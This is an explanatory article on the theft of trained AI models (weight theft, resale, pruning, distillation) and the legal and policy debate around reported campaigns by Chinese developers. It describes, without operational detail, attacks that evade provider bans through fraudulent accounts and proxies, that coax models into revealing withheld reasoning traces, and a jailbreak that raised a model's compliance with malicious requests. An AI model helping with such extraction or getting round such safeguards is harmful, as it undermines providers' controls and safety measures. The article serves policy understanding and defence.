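# Theft of trained AI models: resale, distillation, pruning and the defences against them

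## What a trained model is and how it can be copied

A trained model is an artificial intelligence program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained models. The largest cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and others can exploit that work in several ways. They can resell the model or access to it. If they have the file of numbers, they can cut it down into a smaller model, a process called pruning. If they have only the model's answers, they can train a second model on them, a process called distillation. Some developers regard all of this as theft when the owner has not agreed to it. Others think only some of it is theft, or that imitating a rival's product is ordinary business.

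### Weights and training

Engineers call the numbers in a trained model weights, or parameters. A language model uses them to compute, from a given text, a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and three English words make about four tokens. Software turns the text into lists of numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

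At the start of training the weights are random, so the model's predictions are useless. The training software feeds in a passage of real text and checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For each weight, the software works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts it a little in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and nobody chooses any single weight. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected material, such as good answers to customers' questions. This may change the model's manner and skills a good deal even if it shifts the weights only slightly.

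Training a model produces a file. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the software developer Simon Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is a little over half a byte per weight. Copying the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours.

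Producing a model's weights is far more expensive than copying them. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For a newer model, xAI's Grok 4, the research group Epoch AI estimated $490 million by pricing some 246 million hours of chip time at about two dollars an hour. xAI's public statements about its computing are vague, so the estimate could be well off.

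These sums cover only the final training run, which accounts for a minority of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D computing spending. Spending has grown a great deal since. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although that figure does not separate training from the cost of serving customers.

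The experiments matter for copying because a follower may be able to skip them. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from publications, rumours or the leaders' own outputs, and so should spend a larger share of its money on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Someone who obtains the weights avoids nearly all of this expense. RAND lists only two other requirements, which are the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. An expert might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Running a very large model costs far less than training it but still takes more than hobbyist equipment. Dell's page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, for example, lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's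 B300 chips as the compatible machine.

The weights are also unusually portable because they form one object that a person could carry off, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company's know-how is spread across its code, its documents and its employees' heads, although some of it can pass in a short conversation. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of his job (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

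### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model, such as Claude, is one whose weights the owner keeps secret. Customers use it through the owner's app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers, usually for a price per token. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Two examples are Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, a model of about 1 trillion parameters whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

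An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Open-weight models can also carry licence conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the business and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Closed models still lead open ones, by about four months according to Mozilla. In the ranking it used, dated 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

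How much a user can see depends on the kind of access. Most customers of a closed model who submit the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is" get only text, here the word "Paris". Some APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, for example (with invented figures) 0.92 for "Paris", 0.02 for "a" and 0.01 for "located". This gives the customer much more information from the same question, because it includes other possible answers. Neither kind of customer sees the weights or the architecture. Security researchers call this black-box access, and they call full knowledge of a model's internals white-box access (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

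Anyone who has the weights can compute all the model's output probabilities for any question and can also alter the model. The owner can close a customer's account but cannot recall a copy of the weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently.

### One model, three routes

Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, spends $500 million training a closed model called Lark and sells its answers at $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.

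Lark could be resold in two ways. An engineer might steal the weights and sell them to a firm that runs them under a new name. The firm would then have a complete copy of Lark as it was on the day of the theft, and Larkmoor could not switch it off. Or a reseller might open accounts with Larkmoor and sell access to people whom Larkmoor will not serve, using a proxy, a server that relays their questions to Lark and its answers back. The weights would stay at Larkmoor, and the reseller would lose access once Larkmoor found and closed the accounts. If Larkmoor had published the weights, third parties could sell access openly, within the terms of the licence. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, seven providers were already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

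Pruning requires the weights. Say the firm that bought the file finds Lark too expensive to run. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. If Lark is one, the firm could find out which experts its own customers' questions rarely use and delete them. Some fine-tuning afterwards would usually repair part of the damage. Deleting half the weights would halve the file, and nearly every number left in it would have started out as one of Larkmoor's. The result is a derived model, meaning one made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, pruning or merging. Owners of open-weight models typically allow derived models, with conditions.

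A rival can distil Lark using only its answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in three steps. The rival writes prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, sends them through the API and records the replies, then trains its own model, the student, until its replies come close to those of Lark, the teacher. A million replies of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000 at Larkmoor's price. The rival also needs a model to use as the student, which adds to the cost. It may fine-tune one it has already trained or start from somebody's open-weight model.

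The student has its own numbers, perhaps far fewer of them and in a different architecture, that produce similar answers to similar questions, and it does not contain Lark's file. Researchers use the term model extraction for any method of reproducing all or part of a model by querying it, and some of those methods try to recover the weights themselves. But Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

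Companies also routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Unauthorised distillation uses the same method without the permission of the teacher's owner. It is hard to prevent because Larkmoor makes its money by selling answers to people it does not know.

### What the law protects

Four kinds of legal right come up in disputes over these routes.

Copyright protects original expression, such as prose, pictures and the text of computer programs, against copying without permission. It does not protect ideas, facts or methods. Many countries also require a human author, so copyright may not cover numbers that software set automatically.

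A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects it against people who acquire it by improper means, such as bribery or breaking in, but not against someone who works it out independently. Once the information is public, protection ends, so an owner who publishes a model's weights gives up any trade secret in them.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from filing, even against people who later invent the same thing on their own. In exchange, the inventor must publish how it works. A new training or pruning method is a more natural subject for a patent than a particular file of weights.

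With few exceptions, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Customers accept terms of service when they open an account, and several large providers' terms forbid using the model's answers to build competing models. A third party who later collects those answers from the web has not agreed to those terms.

### Where opinion divides

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Anthropic used the phrase "illicitly extract". People who accept every fact in the accusation can still disagree about what was wrong with the developers' conduct.

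Some people consider unauthorised copying theft whether the copier takes the model's file or collects millions of its answers, because either way the copier gets, without paying, a capability the owner paid for. Others object only to the fraudulent access, meaning the false names and broken terms of service. They would punish that but allow distillation itself, which honest developers use every day. A third group argues that competitors in every industry learn from rivals' products, and that AI developers have little standing to object because they trained their own models on other people's writing.

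The three agree most about a file stolen in a break-in, since neither a defence of distillation nor a defence of learning from rivals covers that. They disagree most about the student model. Much there depends on what the copy contains, because a student that has absorbed most of its teacher's ability is easier to describe as stolen goods than one that has picked up a style. It also depends on the law, which differs between countries and between a resold file, a pruned one and a distilled imitation. In practice, it matters whether an owner can prove that a model is a copy and whether anyone can prevent copying at a tolerable cost. A rule against distillation that nobody could enforce would mostly restrain the developers who were willing to obey it.

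## The case that unauthorised copying is theft

People who regard unauthorised copying as theft first point out that the owner paid to build the model, including for the experiments that failed, and took the risk that it would turn out worse than its rivals. The copier gets much of the benefit but bears little of the cost or risk, whether it took the weights or only the model's outputs.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, compared distillation with older industrial espionage, in which spies broke into a company's network to steal its trade secrets. The group pointed out that a break-in is often unnecessary when the company sells access to its model, because a customer can use the API to try to clone some of the model's abilities. It called this intellectual property theft even though the access itself may be legitimate. Google's terms of service forbid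 distilling its Gemini models without permission, but under this definition a customer can commit theft without lying about anything. That is a broader claim than Anthropic's, which relies heavily on the use of false accounts.

Owners argue that a customer who pays for a model's answers has not paid for the ability behind them. In the earlier example of the invented model Lark, 16 million replies would cost a rival $480,000, about a thousandth of the $500 million spent on training. The rival would also have to pay to build the student model, but it would skip most of the research.

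Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how US developers spend billions on computing and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees. They can do so only if other companies cannot sell much the same abilities for less. A company that distils a model and then publishes the student's weights gives those abilities to everyone at the original developer's expense. Investors who expect this will put up less money for the next model.

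It is hard to tell whether copying has begun to discourage developers from investing in new models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing AI models* (Eastland) reports that US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars, but that figure is too imprecise to test. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, gives two views of how investors might react. Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, expected worries about future profits to dominate. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought copying might instead show the original's value, since many American businesses did not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models. Ritter also called Anthropic's revenue growth "incredible", although he questioned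 how long it would last. The incentive argument is so far a forecast, though nobody can know how much developers would have spent if copying were impossible.

### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed account from any of the developers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, through which they generated over 16 million exchanges. Commercial proxy services supplied the access. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

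MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total, but its requests may have been unusually valuable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek had Claude do some of the scoring, against written criteria. It also had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave it traces that a student model could learn from. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

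Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence by comparing IP addresses, account infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used their metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made its campaign harder to detect, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's published product plans.

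Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also move quickly to better models, so the switch alone would be weak evidence of copying. It is stronger evidence alongside the campaign's 13 million exchanges, which were concentrated on a few skills.

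In a letter to senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account if all of them were active throughout, so a single account could have passed for a busy customer. Eastland reported that Anthropic presented the campaign as defiance of a White House memo against distillation, which came out on 23 April. By Anthropic's own dates, the campaign began a day earlier.

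Google's narrower disclosure included a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts whose operators tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces, which users usually see only in summary. They instructed it to keep its "thinking content" in the user's main language. The Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time and said it had protected the traces. It named no company, but attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Its report is therefore evidence that unauthorised distillation is common, but not that Chinese companies do most of it.

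OpenAI made its allegations in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, dated 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities that OpenAI and other American developers had built. It said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. In a passage about Chinese developers in general, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said they had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that generate synthetic data, clean it and then train the student to prefer better answers. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers.

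### What the US government alleged

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, adopted much of this case in the April memo. He accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models. In July he wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" for Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Kratsios distinguished ordinary distillation from covert, large-scale distillation, which he described as "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" (Quartz, 2026).

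On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further. Their joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation campaigns from China named six companies and listed the models each had used. The details for Z.ai come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

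| Company | Period | US models | What the company sought, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude models, five GPT models, two Gemini models and Grok 4 | Training data for V3 and R1, including legal work, writing and reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Mathematics and software engineering, among other skills, for models including Kimi K2 and K3 |
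| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five GPT models | Coding and agentic work for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

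The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained by distillation. If they are right, the low cost that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025 was partly due to American research spending.

They inferred the "core" claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They put the total at billions of tokens, which is small beside the trillions used in a large model's main training but could be a lot for fine-tuning, so the volume alone doesn't show how much the companies depended on distillation. The lists also need careful reading, because several of the models listed for DeepSeek came out after R1, and Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published.

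The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

### What evidence is public

The accusers have not published most of their evidence. Anthropic published the number of exchanges, the skills each company sought and the kinds of clues it used, along with one prompt written to resemble those it had seen. It did not publish the account records, internet addresses or metadata, or name the researchers it had traced. It may have good reason to be cautious, because publishing the clues would teach distillers what to hide. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Kratsios did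 not say in his post what information he had about Moonshot. The agencies listed models, periods and techniques, but not the records tying particular requests to particular companies.

The accounts partly support one another. OpenAI and Anthropic separately described DeepSeek staff and networks of resellers, and Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its findings. The agencies' advisory is less independent than it looks, because it repeats details that Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to press its claims, because it was preparing to sell shares and wanted the government to penalise companies that distil its models.

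Even complete account records would show only that someone collected the answers, not whether the answers were used to train a particular model. Anthropic came closest to establishing this with MiniMax, where it could compare the traffic with the product that followed, but it did not publish the comparison.

### The national-security argument

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to stay ahead in AI. Distillation weakens that policy because it lets a developer with fewer chips gain abilities that would otherwise take a lot of computing to develop. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The current lead is much shorter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall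 capabilities similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)).

Anthropic adds that distillation misleads policymakers, who may take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that chip controls have failed when some of that progress came from American models. The strength of this point depends on how much of the progress came from distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

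A second concern is that copies lose their safeguards. American developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and run filters alongside them. A student model learns from the answers its developer collects, and someone gathering examples of good code has little reason to include refusals. The filters stay on the owner's servers. The student may therefore gain the original model's skills without its safeguards. If its developer then publishes the weights, others can strip out any safeguards that remain.

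Kratsios made the stronger accusation that distillers "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic said only that distilled models were unlikely to keep their safeguards, which fits the public test results better. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. But a developer has to train refusals into a model whether or not it distilled anything, so weak safeguards may reflect the developer's priorities rather than the source of its data. CAISI described the performance of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on safeguards and security as mixed, although the agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling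 too.

Military use is the third concern. The Chinese armed forces have signed dozens of procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Jamestown Foundation research cited by Just Security. The contracts show that commercial models reach the military, but not how much those models gained from distilling American ones. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. It argues that if a Chinese company had built a similar model first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it. Distillation alone could not have put a Chinese company first, because it needs a teacher model that already has the ability. It could help China catch up sooner, as Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview in its letter to the senators. However, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview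 only to selected partners, so a distiller with ordinary accounts would have had to use Anthropic's weaker models.

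## The case for punishing fraudulent access, not distillation

The American developers complain largely about how the Chinese companies obtained answers from their models, and some lawyers and researchers think only that was wrong. They would punish a company for lying about its identity to get access to Claude, but they regard training a model on Claude's answers as a separate act that is legitimate in itself.

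*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Bahrad Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, makes this argument most fully. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, reached a similar conclusion in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Lambert wrote that the problem with the campaigns Anthropic disclosed was "less the distillation and more the means of attack", and would call them jailbreaking or abuse. Lambert worries that the phrase "distillation attack" makes an ordinary research technique sound criminal.

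People who want tougher action sometimes seem to draw the same line. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post in which it accused the three Chinese companies. The American think tank SCSP writes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, "The key distinction is authorization." But authorisation can mean permission to use the service or permission to train on what it returns. Anthropic's terms forbid even paying customers to train a competing model on Claude's answers, but Sokhansanj does not consider a paying customer who does so a thief.

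### What a distiller takes

Sokhansanj notes that a distiller never sees the model's weights or source code, and asks what existing kind of intellectual property the distiller could have stolen. Distillation cannot infringe copyright in the developer's code, because it does not copy any. It does not by itself use a patented method, and the leading developers have not claimed that it does. Trade secrets are a closer call, but ordinary answers are hard to consider secret when anyone with an account can get them. A distiller with thousands of accounts can learn more than any single customer, and one US appeals court has treated the mass scraping of individually public insurance quotes as a possible trade-secret violation. Sokhansanj thinks that case, which also involved a private database and copied code, does not extend to distillation.

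Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares the distiller to a student who attends a professor's public lectures and takes careful notes. A closer comparison for the companies Anthropic accused would be a student who got in with a forged pass, since Claude was not open to them. On the access-based view, the university could punish the forgery but could not claim to own what the student had learned.

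Helen Toner (2026) made the same point about weights from a national-security standpoint in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She said distillation can shorten or replace some stages of a rival's training, chiefly by supplying data, but cannot be used to "steal" a model wholesale. She therefore ranked protecting weights well above stopping distillation.

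This position therefore does not defend anyone who resells or prunes stolen weights. Sokhansanj would reserve trade-secret law, with its criminal penalties, for actual theft of secrets. A firm that bought the stolen weights of Lark, the model of the invented company Larkmoor, could not excuse itself by pruning them. The position also does not defend reselling access through false accounts, because the reseller deceives the provider about who is using the model.

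Sokhansanj allowed one exception for distillation, saying the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning chains or token-by-token probabilities that the provider did not release. In July Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence of this. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption. The activity had begun in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it said it had shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a core group to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence of this.

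If OpenAI's account is right, some distillers have obtained information that the provider withheld from every customer, which makes a trade-secret claim over that material much more plausible. This is consistent with the view that the wrong lies in access, since the operators tricked a system into revealing what it was built to withhold. But a rule about false names and evaded bans would be too narrow, because a customer using a real name could have done the same thing.

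### Who owns an answer

A government could respond to the gaps in existing law by making a model's answers the provider's property. Sokhansanj objects that this would give providers a new right to control text they did not write. The customer supplies the question and software computes the reply.

A property right would also bind many more people than Larkmoor's contracts with its customers do. If Larkmoor owned Lark's answers, it would have a claim against a website that published some of them and against a researcher who collected that website's pages as training data. AI-written text is now so common online that anyone assembling a large body of web text might then need permission from several AI companies.

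Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that it would be bizarre for a dictionary's publisher to control how readers use a word they learned from it. The position of AI providers is odder still, because several disclaim ownership of the answers, or assign any rights in them to the customer, and then forbid the customer to use them to compete. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think enforcing such terms would amount to "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They acknowledge that if courts refuse to enforce these terms, developers also lose a tool against harmful uses such as disinformation. They would prefer that legislatures decide which uses to ban, rather than companies setting the rules privately.

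Ownership would also be hard to trace. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of examples and trains a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs that model over a huge number of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. It is unclear whether the last model counts as distilled from GPT. A court enforcing a property right would have to decide this, whereas a court applying an access-based rule would only have to ask how the developer got the first batch.

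A legislature could write a narrower right. In a slide presentation on distillation rules, Guan proposes a complete ban on distillation by "improper means", such as hacking or circumvention, with exemptions for non-commercial research and for trivial use. Such exemptions would answer part of the objection. Sokhansanj also fears that Congress might define distillation as trade-secret theft with foreign companies in mind, and that American companies would then use the definition in lawsuits against one another.

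### Breaking the terms and evading a ban

Another argument for treating distillation as theft relies on the provider's terms of service. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from an AI policy institute, distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract abilities in violation of those terms without making the corresponding investment. Sokhansanj replies that if every breach of terms counted as theft, the idea would have no limit. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, also forbid sharing a login, so a subscriber who lent a password to a relative would be a thief. A company could also create new kinds of theft by changing its terms.

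Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended a narrower version to Congress, according to Just Security, which would make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in violation of the terms. This would not criminalise lending a password, but a start-up that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and trained a model on the replies would still be committing a crime.

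Under the access-based view, that start-up has at most broken a contract. Larkmoor could close its account and might sue, although Henderson and Lemley found that developers had not yet sought damages or court orders for breaches of this kind. The start-up's access becomes fraudulent if it returns under a false name after the ban. Sokhansanj thinks this could violate the federal computer-fraud statute, which generally does not cover a customer who only misuses access it was given.

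This line gives providers more power than it may appear to, because they decide whom to ban. Larkmoor could ban any rival it caught training on Lark, then treat the rival's return as fraud. Variant's *License to Distill*, written by an investment firm with a declared interest in challengers to the big developers, expects the developers to invest in blocking partly because a ban strengthens their later legal claims. An access-based law would give Larkmoor some of the control over competitors that Sokhansanj does not want it to have, but no control over answers that other people already had.

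### Securing access and measuring the harm

Sokhansanj starts with the developers, who should detect users getting round their controls, recognise attempts to generate training data, and refuse suspicious requests. The government could help by sharing intelligence about proxy networks and prosecuting people who evade bans. It could also give developers an antitrust safe harbour, an assurance that cooperating on defence will not count as illegal collusion. Without one, competitors who agree on which customers to turn away could look like a cartel. Toner said companies already exchange some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law but, judging from private conversations, their lawyers were advising them to limit it.

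Toner treats distillation as one of many kinds of misuse, alongside scams and cyberattacks, which providers already monitor for. Better monitoring would help against all of them. A policy aimed only at distillation might divert staff from detecting Chinese use of American models in cyberattacks, a task Toner considers potentially more important. Stricter controls would also wrongly flag some honest customers.

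Much of this programme is uncontroversial. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory in September also recommended better detection and intelligence-sharing between companies. The agencies went further and advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas one whose request was refused could at least complain.

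Sokhansanj accepts that stronger measures might be justified if distillation spreads dangerous abilities, and proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, find out whether it does. CAISI would examine four things:

- whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities
- whether it passes on safeguards or strips them away
- whether existing open-weight models would help a developer just as much
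- which kinds of access matter most

Sokhansanj doubts that the effect is large, partly because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, whose models are among China's best. This is weak evidence, because the figure covers only Claude and the agencies later listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models among DeepSeek's sources. Benchmark scores don't settle the matter either, because, as SCSP notes, they cannot separate China's own engineering progress from gains due to distillation. By SCSP's reading of an index that combines more than 50 tests, the American lead over China shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025.

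CAISI already tests Chinese models for dangerous skills. With its British counterpart, it measured how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But no one can tell from a model's score where it acquired the skill. Researchers could measure how much distillation can add by training two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and comparing them. Measuring how much it actually added to Kimi K3 would require Moonshot's records.

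IAPS draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It acknowledges disagreement over how much distillation helps, since a teacher's answers do not always improve a student, but it favours a precautionary response because the potential harm is serious. Delay is risky because nobody can recall a dangerous student model once its developer has published the weights. But acting early could permanently restrict a common research method over a small effect.

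### Whether the copier keeps the gains

The most serious problem with punishing only fraudulent access is that the copier keeps what it learned. Suppose Larkmoor catches a rival distilling Lark through false accounts and closes the accounts. The rival still has the replies and the student model it trained on them. Just Security calls private defences "triage" and argues that a company in the rival's position can expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. IAPS adds that the companies Anthropic and others named presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the likely penalty was trivial.

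Prosecution may not change that calculation. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, thinks that campaigns using thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the computer-fraud statute, but that charges against people in China are often unenforceable. Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, considers information-sharing and best practices reasonable but likens them to the measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He would rely more on restricting chip sales. Variant notes that some courts count only harm to the provider's computers, not the value of what the defendant took, so even a defendant within reach of an American court might face little punishment.

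If an American court cannot enforce a fraud judgment against a company in China, it cannot enforce a judgment based on a property right in a model's answers either. Such a right would mainly restrain American start-ups and universities. Maldonado warns against stopping US developers from distilling while foreign ones do it unpunished, and Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of what Congress bans.

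The government could penalise a company heavily for a campaign of fraudulent access even if no one owns the model's answers. Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as a possible tool, though more as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. Just Security wants severe sanctions and would base them on national-security powers, partly because it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

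The best reply is that good security stops the copier from getting the gains in the first place. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. That would be a large improvement on banning accounts one at a time, but it may still leave a determined distiller with a good deal of data. Cutting the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba by that much would leave between 288,000 and 2.9 million, more than it attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic is also estimating activity that its organisers are trying to hide.

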